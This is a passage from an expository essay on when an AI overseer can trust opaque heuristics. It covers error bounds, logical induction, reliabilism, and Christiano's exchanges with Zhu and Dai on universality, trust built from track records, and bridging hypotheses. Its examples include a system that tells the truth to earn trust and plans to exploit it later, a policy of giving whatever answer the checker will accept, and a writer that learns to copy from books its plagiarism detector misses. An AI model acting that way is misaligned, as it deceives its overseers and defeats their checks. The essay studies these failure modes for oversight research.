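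The bounds also apply only to errors that somebody scored. The overseer who gave a plagiarised story 9 out of 10 recorded it as a success, and a hundred more such stories would lengthen the record without improving it. If a checker notices only one failure in ten, a program that fails at rate *p* appears to fail at *p*/10, so the 95% bound after 1,000 apparently clean tests is about 3%, ten times the usual figure. If the checker can't notice a certain kind of failure, no number of tests can bound its rate.

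The same applies to the image classifier's implied belief about a curve, since the record covers only labels. To infer from accurate labels that the belief is also accurate, we need an assumption about how the program produces its labels, and neither bound includes one. The statistics would be consistent with a program that labels dogs perfectly while every belief an observer ascribes to it about curves is false.

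### Reasoners that learn whom to trust

The bounds treat each answer as a draw from a population, but many questions don't naturally fit that description. Logic determines whether a program will ever stop running or whether a chess position is won, and someone with all the relevant facts may still lack the time to work out the answer. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, studied how a reasoner with limited time should assign probabilities to such claims.

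Ordinary probability theory doesn't help here. If the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from any truth, including 1 + 1 = 2, so the laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Real people can't generally meet this requirement, since few of us know the digit.

Garrabrant and colleagues instead imagine a market with a share for each mathematical claim. The share pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents stands for a probability of 75%. A slow process proves theorems one after another, while traders see the history of prices and buy and sell by any method a computer can run efficiently (in polynomial time). A trader exploits the market if, given what the proofs so far leave open, its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are not. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices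 no such trader can exploit, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can be one.

The "provability induction" theorem bears most directly on trust in opaque heuristics. Suppose a heuristic quickly produces a new claim each day, forever, and every claim is provable, though the proofs may be enormously long. Then the probability that a logical inductor assigns to the *n*th claim on the *n*th day approaches 1 as *n* grows. The inductor eventually assigns high probability to each new claim on the day it arrives, perhaps long before anyone could prove it.

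The proof shows how a trader could profit otherwise. If the price of the day's claim kept falling below 90 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect the dollar, and start again. It would make at least 10 cents each time and never have more than a dollar at risk, so its profits would grow without limit. A logical inductor allows no such trader. The trader needs to know which claims the heuristic will produce, but not why they are true.

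Garrabrant and colleagues compare an overseer with an opaque but successful heuristic to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, and the heuristic to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often produced results without rigorous proofs. In their telling, Hardy verifies enough of the results to begin trusting the later ones, including those whose proofs are beyond him.

But the theorem doesn't limit how long Hardy may take to make up his mind. It holds in the limit, and the probabilities may become accurate only extremely late. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, note that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a task. The statistical bounds are much more useful here, because an overseer can use them to calculate a failure rate from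 the number of tests.

The theorem also assumes that every claim on the list has a proof, so the slow process eventually confirms even the claims that the reasoner accepted early. An overseer is usually in a worse position, because some of a system's claims may never be checked. The overseer then can't tell from the track record whether a heuristic is right everywhere or only where somebody can check.

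The track record of a heuristic that is right only some of the time can mislead. A logical inductor is well calibrated in a limited sense. If it keeps giving probabilities near 80% to a list of claims that will eventually be proved or disproved, and the proportion that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. But the proportion may not converge. *Logical Induction* describes claims that come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where one unpredictable digit of π decides whether a whole cluster is true. A sensible reasoner gives each claim 50%, but a billion claims in a row may then come true, which makes its record look terrible even though its probabilities were reasonable. Garrabrant and colleagues can guarantee unbiased estimates in cases like this only for selected claims spaced far enough apart that the reasoner can learn whether one is true before it judges the next. Correlated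 errors make the 3/*n* rule unreliable for much the same reason.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar idea to choices. An agent faces one decision after another and receives a reward between 0 and 1 each time. It also has a set of hypotheses, which here are rules of any kind that recommend an option and promise a certain reward for taking it. The agent tests a hypothesis by doing what it recommends. The record of a hypothesis is a running total over its tests:

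record = sum of (reward received − reward promised)

If a hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.9 per test but earns 0.6 on average, it falls short by about 0.3 each time, so after 100 tests its record, the running total of these shortfalls, is about −30. A "boundedly rational inductive agent" must not overestimate its own rewards on average in the long run. And if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects, the agent may keep rejecting it only if the hypothesis's record falls without limit, so a short run of bad results is not enough.

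An auction can produce such an agent. In each round, the hypotheses bid the reward they promise, up to their current wealth. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid, and keeps the resulting reward. A hypothesis that promises too much goes broke, while one that keeps its promises can go on bidding. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which shrinks over time but adds up without limit, so even a bankrupt one eventually gets another chance. The auction never examines how a hypothesis reaches its recommendations.

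Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the agent can efficiently identify an option with a guaranteed minimum payoff and calculate that minimum, it will earn at least that much on average in the long run. A second theorem covers options whose payoffs are too hard to predict. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure payment and a remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0. If nobody with the agent's computing power can predict these digits, the agent learns to choose the digit when the sure payment is below one half and the sure payment when it is above one half.

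An agent that judges every hypothesis computable within a certain time limit needs more time than that limit, except in trivial cases, but the extra factor can grow as slowly as one likes. This resembles Christiano's hope that an overseer need be only slightly more powerful than the computation it oversees. The agent's task is much easier than the overseer's, though, because it only has to find out which hypotheses lead to the reward they predict, and can ignore everything else they imply about the world.

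The guarantees omit much that matters for safety. They hold only in the long run, and the agent considers only the reward from the present decision, not its effects on later ones. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, a catastrophe counts in the average as the loss of at most one round's reward. The agent also learns that a recommendation is dangerous by following it. Finally, the guarantees take the reward as given, so if the overseer scores plagiarised stories 9 out of 10, a hypothesis that recommends plagiarism and promises 0.9 will receive the promised reward every time.

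### The clairvoyant who has no reason to trust himself

These theorems describe when a reasoner will come to rely on a source that keeps being right. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the reasoner is then justified in believing the source. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs, a view called reliabilism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) traces part of its appeal to its "naturalistic potential". How often a process gets things right is an ordinary fact about the world, and the believer doesn't need to be able to explain the process. For example, most people can't explain how their eyesight works, but they still seem justified in believing what they see.

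Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, quote Goldman's comparison with an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that tomorrow's cup will be good too, provided the machine is still there, while a lucky good cup from an unreliable machine does not. This is true even if the drinker doesn't know how the machine works.

Laurence BonJour's 1980 objection to reliabilism concerns Norman, who is a reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects but has no evidence for or against anyone, himself included, having such a power. One day his clairvoyance gives him the true belief that the President is in New York. Reliabilism seems to imply that he is justified in believing this. BonJour thought this was plainly wrong, because from Norman's perspective the belief is no better than a hunch. Erik Olsson's bibliography *Reliabilism* lists the case among the standard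 objections, together with Keith Lehrer's similar case of Truetemp, a man who has accurate beliefs about the temperature because a surgeon secretly put a device in his head. Truetemp has no idea why he has these beliefs.

Goldman responded that a justified belief must also survive the person's other reliable ways of thinking. If Norman had reflected, he should have concluded that people don't have clairvoyant powers, and dropped the belief. On this account, reliability is still the basis of justification, but Norman's own view of his situation also matters.

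Now suppose Norman writes down 1,000 hunches about where the President is, checks each against the newspapers, and finds them all correct. He is then surely entitled to rely on his next hunch, although he understands clairvoyance no better than before. So a known track record does answer the objection for somebody in Norman's new position, but partly by meeting BonJour's demand that Norman have a reason he can state. A neighbour who has read the record could give the same reason without being clairvoyant. An overseer with a well-tested program is in the neighbour's position. The record justifies the overseer in accepting the program's next label, and an equally reliable program with no record would give the overseer no reason for confidence.

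However, a diary of Norman's hunches can only serve as a track record for a particular type of hunch. His hunch that the President is in New York counts as a hunch, a hunch about the President, and a hunch on a cloudy day. Each type may have a different success rate, so reliabilists need to say which one matters. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* gives the example of a belief formed by looking at a computer. That belief comes from vision, from vision in good conditions, and from vision in good conditions at that very place and time.

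Suppose an image program has labelled 1,000 photographs correctly, including 20 taken at night. The record supports an error rate of at most 0.3% for photographs in general, but only of at most 14% for photographs taken at night. If the next photograph is of a dog at night, the overseer has to decide which figure applies. That depends on whether darkness makes a difference to the program, which the record can't settle. The overseer needs some other source for this, which might be general knowledge of cameras and animals or some knowledge of how the program works.

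A record also has to be independent of the procedure it supports. Philosophers discuss this problem under the names of bootstrapping and easy knowledge. In Jonathan Vogel's example, a driver who has never tested her petrol gauge sees that it reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. She then counts this as a case in which the gauge was right. After a month she has a flawless record, but it is no evidence that the gauge is accurate, because she never checked the tank any other way. An overseer that uses a copy of a system to check the system's answers takes some of the same risk, because the copy may share the errors that the check is supposed to find.

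### Computational reliabilism and its critics

Durán and Formanek adapted reliabilism to computer simulations, which raise many of the same difficulties as opaque programs. They start from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's account of epistemic opacity, in which a process is opaque to anyone who doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", and essentially opaque to anyone who, by nature, could never know them all. Durán and Formanek read these elements as the steps of a justification, which a person has to be able to reach and then check. A climate simulation has far too many steps for that, even if all its code is available to read.

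Durán and Formanek argue that researchers can be justified in believing the results of such a simulation even though nobody can check every step. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, the belief is justified if the simulation is a reliable process, one that yields trustworthy results most of the time. Nobody can establish this reliability by following the calculation, so the evidence for it has to come from outside the calculation. They name four sources of such evidence.

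- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model it is meant to solve. Validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- Robustness analysis. Researchers build several different models of the same thing and see whether they agree, then look for a shared structure that explains the agreement.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, through which researchers learn which techniques work.
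- Expert knowledge, both in choosing the assumptions of a simulation and in judging whether its results fall within a plausible range.

Durán and Formanek consider an expert's word alone a rather weak source, because it may be idiosyncratic, and put more weight on verification and validation. They don't measure how much reliability each source supports. The ranking also varies by subject. In climate science, where validation data are scarce, they think expert knowledge has to count for more.

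Their example of robustness comes from two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One followed individual people through a detailed model of Italian society, and the other divided the population into larger groups and tracked the travel between them. Both predicted similar timing for the epidemic's peak. The model with larger groups had 5% to 10% more of the population falling ill, which the researchers could explain by its assumption that people within a group mix evenly. The agreement on timing is some reason to believe that prediction, because two quite different models are less likely to share a mistake than two similar ones.

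Durán and Formanek depart from Goldman's traditional reliabilism, which requires a process to be reliable but doesn't require anyone to have reason to think it is. They think this fails to explain why scientists spend so much effort checking their methods. It also leaves a gap, because a simulation that depends on random numbers gives worthless results if the generator is faulty, however sound everything else is. So in computational reliabilism a researcher may rely on a simulation without following its steps, but anyone who claims that a checking method is reliable has to give reasons. Those reasons may depend on further methods, which also need reasons, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

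This amendment would deal with Norman's case, since he could offer no reasons until he started his diary. It also moves the theory somewhat closer to BonJour's view. The researcher doesn't need to know why each step of the calculation is right, but somebody has to know why the tests are good ones.

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the theory from simulations to machine learning, where a search finds the program. He argues that an output is justified if a reliable algorithm produced it, whereas most work on justifying an algorithm's outputs emphasises transparency, or showing how the algorithm works inside. His position is "externalist", meaning that what justifies the output can be something a user couldn't learn by inspecting the algorithm.

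Some of the original sources provide much weaker support here. Verification compares a program with the mathematical model it is meant to solve, and a program that a search picked for its results has no such model. Engineers can verify that the training code ran as intended, but they have nothing to verify the resulting rule against. Robustness analysis needs models that differ in structure. Training the same network twice from different random starting points would provide much less variety than the two Italian simulations did, and if both networks learned from the same flawed data, their agreement might only show that the flaw is easy to learn. The second half of the analysis, finding the structure that explains the agreement, requires someone to understand the models at least in part. Validation still applies, but for an opaque program it relies on the same evidence as the track record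 and has the same statistical limits.

Julian Newman rejects the theory's starting point. He regards opacity as a symptom of bad software engineering. If people build a program from well-designed modules, he argues, it won't be opaque, and they can find and correct its errors. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity, because it deliberately hides the details of one layer from people working on another. Both sides are discussing software that people designed. Newman's remedy would be hard to apply to a program that emerged from a search, since nobody chose its modules and it may not have any.

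Humphreys himself raised an objection that matters more for AI safety. Reliabilists judge a process by how often it is right, but he argued that even one serious error can be enough reason to withdraw trust from an algorithm, however good its average. He called such errors statistically insignificant but serious. Durán has defended computational reliabilism by setting out further conditions that an algorithm should meet, which are meant to prevent these errors.

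Humphreys's objection is a philosophical counterpart to the problem of the three million tests. A program that never fails would produce a record of 100,000 clean cases, but so would a program that fails catastrophically once in a million uses, about nine times in ten. Any condition that rules out the second program must therefore rely on something besides the record, such as an expert's knowledge of which errors would be disastrous, or an argument that a program of this kind can't make them.

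## When an overseer may rely on a heuristic it does not understand

Christiano wanted an overseer to understand everything a heuristic implies about its subject, not just trust the heuristic's track record. In 2019, Alex Zhu and Wei Dai questioned whether an overseer could understand these implications without first working out how the heuristic works.

### A theorem prover that thinks like Ramanujan

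Zhu raised the problem in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong. Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 mathematical results, many of them new, and credited his family goddess with his insight. The post retells how a friend gave Ramanujan a puzzle about a street where the houses are numbered 1 to *n* and the house numbers below *x* have the same sum as those above it. The task is to find *n* and *x* for a street of 50 to 500 houses. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction, an endless nested fraction, that gave the solution for every street with this property. He said he knew immediately that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and "the answer came to my mind".

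Checking an answer is much easier than finding one this way. The solution is house number 204 on a street of 288 houses. The numbers from 1 to 203 add up to 20,706, and so do the numbers from 205 to 288.

Zhu imagined an AI theorem prover that reasons as Ramanujan did. If HCH, the tree of people consulting copies of themselves, is ascription universal, its beliefs must dominate the prover's. Zhu agreed that people reasoning in explicit steps could verify the prover's results, since mathematicians have now proved nearly all of Ramanujan's claims. But Zhu saw no reason to think explicit steps could reproduce the intuitions behind those claims, and knew of no later mathematician who thought as Ramanujan did. Zhu thought universality required reproducing the intuitions, but allowed that this might be a mistake.

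A commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* thought the legend exaggerated. The street puzzle requires *x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which rearranges to (2*n* + 1)² − 8*x*² = 1. This is a case of Pell's equation, which mathematicians routinely solve with continued fractions. An experienced mathematician might recognise it within a minute. The commenter also quoted an account of the mathematician Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in the notebooks Ramanujan filled before he went to Cambridge. Berndt is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step. If so, a tree of excellent mathematicians could probably think as he did.

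This weakens the historical example more than it weakens Zhu's argument. Ramanujan was human and learned mathematics partly from books, so it would not be surprising if other people could follow his thinking, but a prover found by a search over programs need not resemble any mathematician.

### Reverse engineering and programming by nudges

Dai guessed that HCH would have to reverse engineer the prover by finding out how and why it works, and then reason in the same way. He thought this was plausible, but he doubted that an overseer only slightly more powerful than the prover would have the resources to do it.

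Most training uses local optimisation, which makes many small changes to the system's parameters. Dai reasoned that an overseer who understands everything the system is doing throughout this process is in effect programming it by hand through those small changes. But somebody who understands a program that well can use better methods, such as writing the parts they want directly.

Dai saw a few ways to respond. Iterated amplification may have less to do with machine learning than it seems to, or it may make sense only if machine learning moves beyond local optimisation. Or researchers may have to find a way to do amplification safely without an overseer who understands everything the system does.

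Another commenter suggested a weaker arrangement for one application, in which the overseer treats any computation it cannot understand within its budget as problematic. The commenter did not think Christiano was proposing this. The arrangement would have the same drawback as refusing to reward anything the overseer cannot understand, which is that a rival without the rule would gain an advantage.

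Nobody confirmed or denied Dai's guesses, so on 20 March 2019 he posted them as a separate question and explained why they mattered. He argued that nudging is a highly constrained way to program, so it is unlikely to beat AI systems that design more advanced AI systems by any method they like, as human programmers do today. Dai presumed that even this freer kind of programming loses to ordinary machine learning, because otherwise nobody would treat machine learning as the standard to beat. If both steps are right, amplification has little chance of competing.

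The second step is a guess about technology, and Dai offered it as one. The argument also depends on its starting premise that the overseer must understand everything the system does, but Christiano answered that the overseer need not.

### When the overseer owes more than a track record

Christiano replied that a universal reasoner may use an intuition "because it works". The reasoner has further obligations only when the intuition reflects additional facts about the world. The past data that justified trusting the intuition cannot confirm those facts.

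Suppose the prover has proposed 500 identities and mathematicians have proved every one. The overseer may rely on the next identity without asking where it came from. But if the intuitions behind these identities also support claims that nobody can prove or test, the overseer cannot ignore those claims, just as it could not ignore the curve in the image example.

Even when a prover makes statements that nobody can check, the overseer may not need to look inside it. Christiano suggested that the overseer first try ordinary Bayesian reasoning. On this argument, the prover's record supports the general claim that its statements are true, and that claim covers the statements nobody can check. A person can state this argument in a sentence. A tree of people can also split it up, because one person can ask another whether the prover's past statements have been true.

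This largely answers Zhu. The people in the tree don't need Ramanujan's intuitions. They can run the prover by following its instructions without any insight, and trust its results because of its record. If the record is also the observer's only reason for trusting the prover, the overseer has that reason too and can reach the same belief, as dominance requires.

The Bayesian argument fails when something is going on inside P that its outputs do not reveal. Christiano's example is a P that tells the truth to earn trust and plans to exploit that trust later. An overseer that dominates P has to know about the plan, and no list of true statements would reveal it.

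Dai asked whether this meant that the overseer needs to reverse engineer a system only far enough to be sure it is not doing something malign. Christiano instead required the overseer to understand what facts the system "knows", whether or not they relate to harm. He said this was still narrower than fully understanding what the system is doing. Asking about facts is useful partly because harm often depends on them. In the plagiarism case, nothing about the passage looks malign until the overseer learns that somebody else wrote it.

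### What a linear regression "knows"

Christiano illustrated the difference with linear regression, a method for fitting a straight-line formula to data. He thought a linear regression "probably doesn't know anything you don't", although running one is much easier than designing a linear model by hand.

Take three houses with floor areas of 50, 80 and 110 square metres, which sold for £160,000, £220,000 and £340,000. Linear regression finds the line that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Its slope is

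slope = sum of (area − average area)(price − average price) / sum of (area − average area)²

The average area is 80 square metres and the average price, in thousands of pounds, is 240. The top of the fraction is (−30)(−80) + (0)(−20) + (30)(100) = 5,400, and the bottom is 900 + 0 + 900 = 1,800, so the slope is 3. The line passes through zero, so the predicted price of a house is £3,000 per square metre. The predictions differ from the three actual prices by £10,000, £20,000 and £10,000.

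An observer could ascribe to this regression the belief that an extra square metre goes with an extra £3,000, and the price estimates that follow from it. Anyone who can read the formula can hold the same beliefs. But the number 3 came from the calculation, not from the overseer. If each house had 200 measurements instead of one, a person would have little chance of setting the numbers well by hand, while a computer would need a fraction of a second.

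Dai's analogy between oversight and programming fails because an overseer can know everything a system knows without being able to design the system. Requiring that knowledge therefore doesn't necessarily reduce training to a slow kind of programming. The overseer also doesn't need to know why the facts are as they are. If the formula takes £20,000 off the price of houses near a certain river, the overseer has to know that such houses sell for less, but not that the river floods, because nothing in the regression represents flooding.

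However, linear regression is close to the easiest case. People chose and named each measurement, so every number in the formula already refers to something the overseer can describe. A neural network computes millions of intermediate quantities that nobody chose or named. The regression example shows that "what it knows" can be much less than "how it works", but we can't infer from it how large the difference is for a system like the Ramanujan prover. Christiano referred Dai to *Towards formalizing universality* for two harder cases: a physical simulation and a method of reasoning unlike any that people use. In both, the overseer first has to work out what the system's quantities stand for.

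### Two hypotheses that fit the same record

Christiano compared two hypotheses about P's statements. The general hypothesis is that they are true in general, and the checked-only hypothesis is that they are true "just in the cases I can check". The Bayesian argument works only if the general hypothesis has the higher prior, meaning the higher probability before the evidence arrives.

Bayes' rule says that the odds between two hypotheses after some evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much more likely the first hypothesis made that evidence than the second:

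odds after = odds before × P(record | general) / P(record | checked-only)

If P has made 500 checked statements and all were true, both hypotheses gave this record a probability of 1. The fraction is therefore 1, and the odds between them don't change. They wouldn't change after 500 million true statements either. A track record can still rule out unreliable processes. If a rival hypothesis is "P is right half the time", each true statement halves its odds, and 20 in a row reduce them by a factor of about a million.

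Only the priors are left to separate them. A common way to set priors is by simplicity: write each hypothesis out in a code of zeros and ones, and halve its prior for every extra bit of length. Suppose the checked-only hypothesis needs *d* more bits, because it has to describe which cases the overseer can check. If the record has ruled out everything else, then

P(checked-only) = 1 / (1 + 2^*d*)

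One extra bit leaves the checked-only hypothesis a chance of one in three. Ten extra bits leave it about one in a thousand.

It may be acceptable for a single procedure to have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right only where somebody can check. But at each round of amplification, the overseer relies on what earlier rounds produced. If it relies on *k* procedures and each has an independent chance ε of having this flaw, the chance that at least one has it is 1 − (1 − ε)^*k*.

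| Extra bits | One procedure | At least one of 100 | At least one of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% | 62% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

To keep the total risk the same, the requirement has to grow by only about one bit each time the number of procedures doubles, so 20 or 30 extra bits would be enough for a very large system. Procedures from the same training method may not be independent, though. If they all share one flaw, the chance that any of them is bad stays near one in a thousand, but they would all fail together.

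The overseer can't collect more bits by testing, because the number of bits depends on how the two hypotheses compare before testing starts.

### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had found the same difficulty in ordinary inductive reasoning. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he invented the word "grue". In a common simplified version, something is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. If that date is still in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. So the same evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the second implies that emeralds first examined after the date will be blue.

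The checked-only hypothesis has the same structure, with "examined before the date" replaced by "checkable". A statement is "trulse" if it is either checkable and true or uncheckable and false. Every statement of P's that has been checked so far is both true and trulse.

Goodman pointed out that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the language. In English, defining "grue" takes a date and two colours. But someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green) would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and otherwise bleen. Likewise, in a language with a short word for "trulse", "P outputs trulse statements" is as short as "P outputs true statements" and doesn't need the ten extra bits.

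A theorem about description length limits this effect, but not by enough to help. Switching between any two general-purpose programming languages never changes the length of the shortest description by more than some fixed number of bits. People usually treat this difference as harmless because enough data will outweigh it. Here the data never favour either hypothesis, so a ten-bit difference from the choice of language remains after any number of tests.

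Goodman's solution was to look at which words people had used successfully in past predictions. People have often projected "green" from old cases to new ones and been right, but nobody has such a history with "grue". An overseer can similarly look at claims that were once uncheckable and later became checkable. When Ramanujan died in 1920, mathematicians could not yet prove many of his claims. If he had been right only about what they could prove by then, the rest would have turned out false, but nearly all of them turned out true.

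That is real evidence, and it came from better checking rather than more of the same. It doesn't rule out a version of the hypothesis in which P is right only about what people can prove today, just as a green emerald found this year doesn't refute a "grue" with a later date. But each advance in checking rules out some versions. An overseer gains most from a check that could not have been predicted from P's training, because a process can hardly be right "just where somebody checks" without information about where that will be.

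### Dai's 50% and Christiano's reply

Dai thought the checked-only hypothesis could end up with a probability of almost 50%. This did not seem safe to him, especially in a scheme that depends on such probabilities many times. He asked whether the overseer needs to make the probability negligible.

Christiano asked where the 50% came from. Dai's message did not include a derivation, but the figure can be derived from Christiano's condition, which requires only that the general hypothesis have a higher prior than the checked-only hypothesis. The checked-only hypothesis could therefore have a prior of up to just under 50%.

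A high figure is also more plausible than the ten-bit calculation suggests, because there are many ways to be right where somebody checks and wrong elsewhere. P might go wrong on uncheckable claims about very large numbers, on those about infinite sets, or only on the hardest tenth of uncheckable claims. Suppose there are 1,000 such hypotheses, each ten bits longer than the general one. Each has about a thousandth of the general hypothesis's weight, so together they have nearly as much weight as it does, and the chance that one of them is true is about 49%.

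Some versions may be hardly any longer. A system trained by a checker could follow the rule "give the answer that the checker will mark as correct". Christiano later called this the "instrumental policy", a name quoted in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, he wrote that fear of it was a large part of why he had avoided the obvious way of training a system to answer honestly. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the choice between this rule and telling the truth to a coin flip if training favors neither, which is more an expression of ignorance than an estimate. *Introduction to inaccessible information* describes a proposal by Christiano for making honest answers more likely, by setting up training so that they can offset their extra complexity by narrowing down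 the possible models of a human.

An overseer can assign a claim a probability near one half and still satisfy dominance. Suppose the observer gives the checked-only hypothesis a probability of one third, and P makes a new claim that nobody can check. The observer believes the claim with probability two thirds. The overseer can do the same, which makes it as well informed as the definition requires. Dai worries that an overseer with this much doubt will either stop using P's uncheckable claims or act on them and often be wrong.

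In his other reply, Christiano said that if P is right only in the cases that somebody checks, that is "probably not catastrophic". He said it becomes catastrophic only once P optimises to make the whole system fail.

Mathematics has a good example of a heuristic whose failures are harmless. A standard formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes there are up to a given number. The heuristic that this estimate is always too high has been right in every case that anybody has checked directly. J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the heuristic fails infinitely often, though the smallest number at which mathematicians know it fails is around 10³¹⁶. These failures don't come from any attempt to deceive, and no engineering project will ever depend on them.

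Another, more general reason to think Christiano is partly right is that people often notice an error's practical consequences, and the error then becomes a checked case. An overseer can recover from such errors if they arrive one at a time and none is too large. The exceptions are claims whose consequences come late or all at once, such as a claim that a dam will stand for 200 years. An honest mistake in such a claim can do as much damage as a deliberate one.

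The reply is weaker when another system is optimising against the heuristic. Suppose the overseer of the fiction-writing system relies on an opaque plagiarism detector that catches every passage copied from a book the overseer can search, and misses every passage copied from any other book. The detector has no plans of its own, and its record is perfect on every case the overseer can check. But the writing system still gets more reward for copying fine prose than for writing an honest story, so training pushes it towards copying from the books the detector misses. Without this pressure, the detector's errors would have been scattered and mostly harmless, but training makes exploiting them the system's best strategy.

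So besides establishing that P is not optimising, the overseer has to consider every system that gains from P's mistakes. In amplification or debate, that includes the system in training. For computations that might trick an overseer, Christiano advised applying universality to the entire process, not just the finished program. That seems right here too, and it means the overseer needs to know what the detector misses, at least wherever the writing system could find out.

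## How an overseer could work out what a heuristic implies

To learn what a plagiarism detector misses, or what else a classifier found in a photograph, an overseer has to infer facts about the world from the program itself. Christiano sketched how this might work in an appendix to *Towards formalizing universality*, which he described as extremely informal. His overseer is HCH, the tree of people consulting copies of themselves, and it faces four kinds of computation. Three start with the same kind of search as the image example. The computation, C, tries programs until it finds one, *f*, that correctly answers a set of past questions, and then runs *f* on new ones. The program might work by deduction, by simulating physics, or by a method that no person uses. In the fourth case, a process that people already trust designs a new process.

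Throughout, the overseer can read *f* and can see the past questions with their answers.

### Repeating a deduction

Suppose *f* answers questions about poker games. It starts from what happened at the table and a list of axioms, such as the rules of poker and "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". It makes a short series of deductions and gives an answer that fits them. An observer can ascribe to C every statement *f* deduces along the way. The search kept *f* because its answers were right, so these statements probably contain real information.

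The overseer can treat the axioms as a hypothesis. It works through *f*'s deductions for the past games and calculates how probable the answers were under the axioms. If they were much more probable under the axioms than under the alternatives, the overseer uses Bayes' rule to favour the axioms. It then repeats the deductions for a new hand and arrives at the same statements as *f*.

Say Bob bluffs half the time, and the axiom puts the chance of a bluff at 80% when he twitches and 20% when he doesn't. In 100 hands where Bob showed his cards, the axiom pointed the right way 80 times. Compared with the claim that twitching means nothing, the odds in favour of the axiom rise by a factor of

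0.8⁸⁰ × 0.2²⁰ / 0.5¹⁰⁰ ≈ 235 million

An observer who believes the axiom because of those 100 hands has no reason for it that the overseer lacks, so dominance can hold.

The record supports an axiom only if the checked answers depended on it. If *f* has another axiom about how Bob plays in tournaments, and none of the 100 hands came from a tournament, the overseer has learned nothing about that axiom. The record can also fail to support an intermediate step in a chain of deductions. Perhaps *f* has one axiom that Bob is anxious when he twitches, and another that he is bluffing when he is anxious. If we replace "anxious" with "excited" in both axioms, all 100 predictions stay the same, so the overseer can't tell from the hands which of the two Bob feels.

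The overseer already uses the word "anxious", so it can still draw on whatever else people know about card players. Christiano notes that the axioms might instead involve alien concepts, which the overseer would first have to translate.

### From atoms to people

A program could also answer questions by simulation. It sets up a physical situation, applies a model M of how such situations change over time, and reads the answer off the result. The overseer can test M as it tests the poker axioms, by running it on past questions and checking that it makes the known answers probable. The overseer can then use M to calculate the physical state in a new case.

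That state may be very hard to interpret. Christiano's extreme example is an atom-by-atom simulation of a room with Alice and Bob in it. The past questions might have been about whether Alice had left by noon, but the simulation also determines what she said to Bob and whether she was angry with him. Christiano admits it is unclear whether a "reasonable" procedure could ascribe beliefs about all this to C, but assumes that one could. The overseer then has to match those beliefs, working from the positions of more than 10²⁸ atoms.

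To connect atoms to people, the overseer needs a bridging hypothesis, a proposed translation of the program's internal quantities into facts in the overseer's own terms. For example, it might identify which atoms make up Alice and which of their movements count as speech. The overseer searches over possible translations and looks for two kinds of evidence.

A translation gains support if it explains facts that the overseer knows from other sources. Suppose a video shows Alice speaking at 40 moments and silent at 40 others, and the translation gets all 80 right. A meaningless translation would do that with probability 1/2⁸⁰, so the overseer should still prefer the accurate one even if it takes nearly 80 more bits to write down. A translation also gains support if the translated facts obey constraints that the overseer already accepts. Even without video, the overseer can reject a translation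 that often puts Alice in two places at once.

Christiano hoped that finding the bridge wouldn't be much harder than finding M. A simulation that correctly answers questions about people must already encode part of the correspondence, since something in *f* has to work out from the atoms that Alice has left. This helps most with facts close to the training questions, so code that locates Alice is of little use for finding out whether she is angry.

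Training the program to translate for itself could let the overseer skip the search, provided the program translates honestly. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training on feedback that depends only on a system's behaviour is certain to make the system honest.

### A wrong bridge that fits every observation

Christiano discussed the bridge again in a later post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. He was writing about an AI system that learns to translate from its own model of the world into a human one, but an overseer looking for a bridge faces the same choice.

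Let *s*′ be a complete history of the room in the program's terms and *s* a history in human terms. The intended bridge, *c*, takes each *s*′ to the *s* that it amounts to. A rival, *c*\*, works out what a camera would have recorded in *s*′, and then asks what a person who saw only the recording would conclude:

*c*\*(*s*′) = P(*s* | O(*s*) = O′(*s*′))

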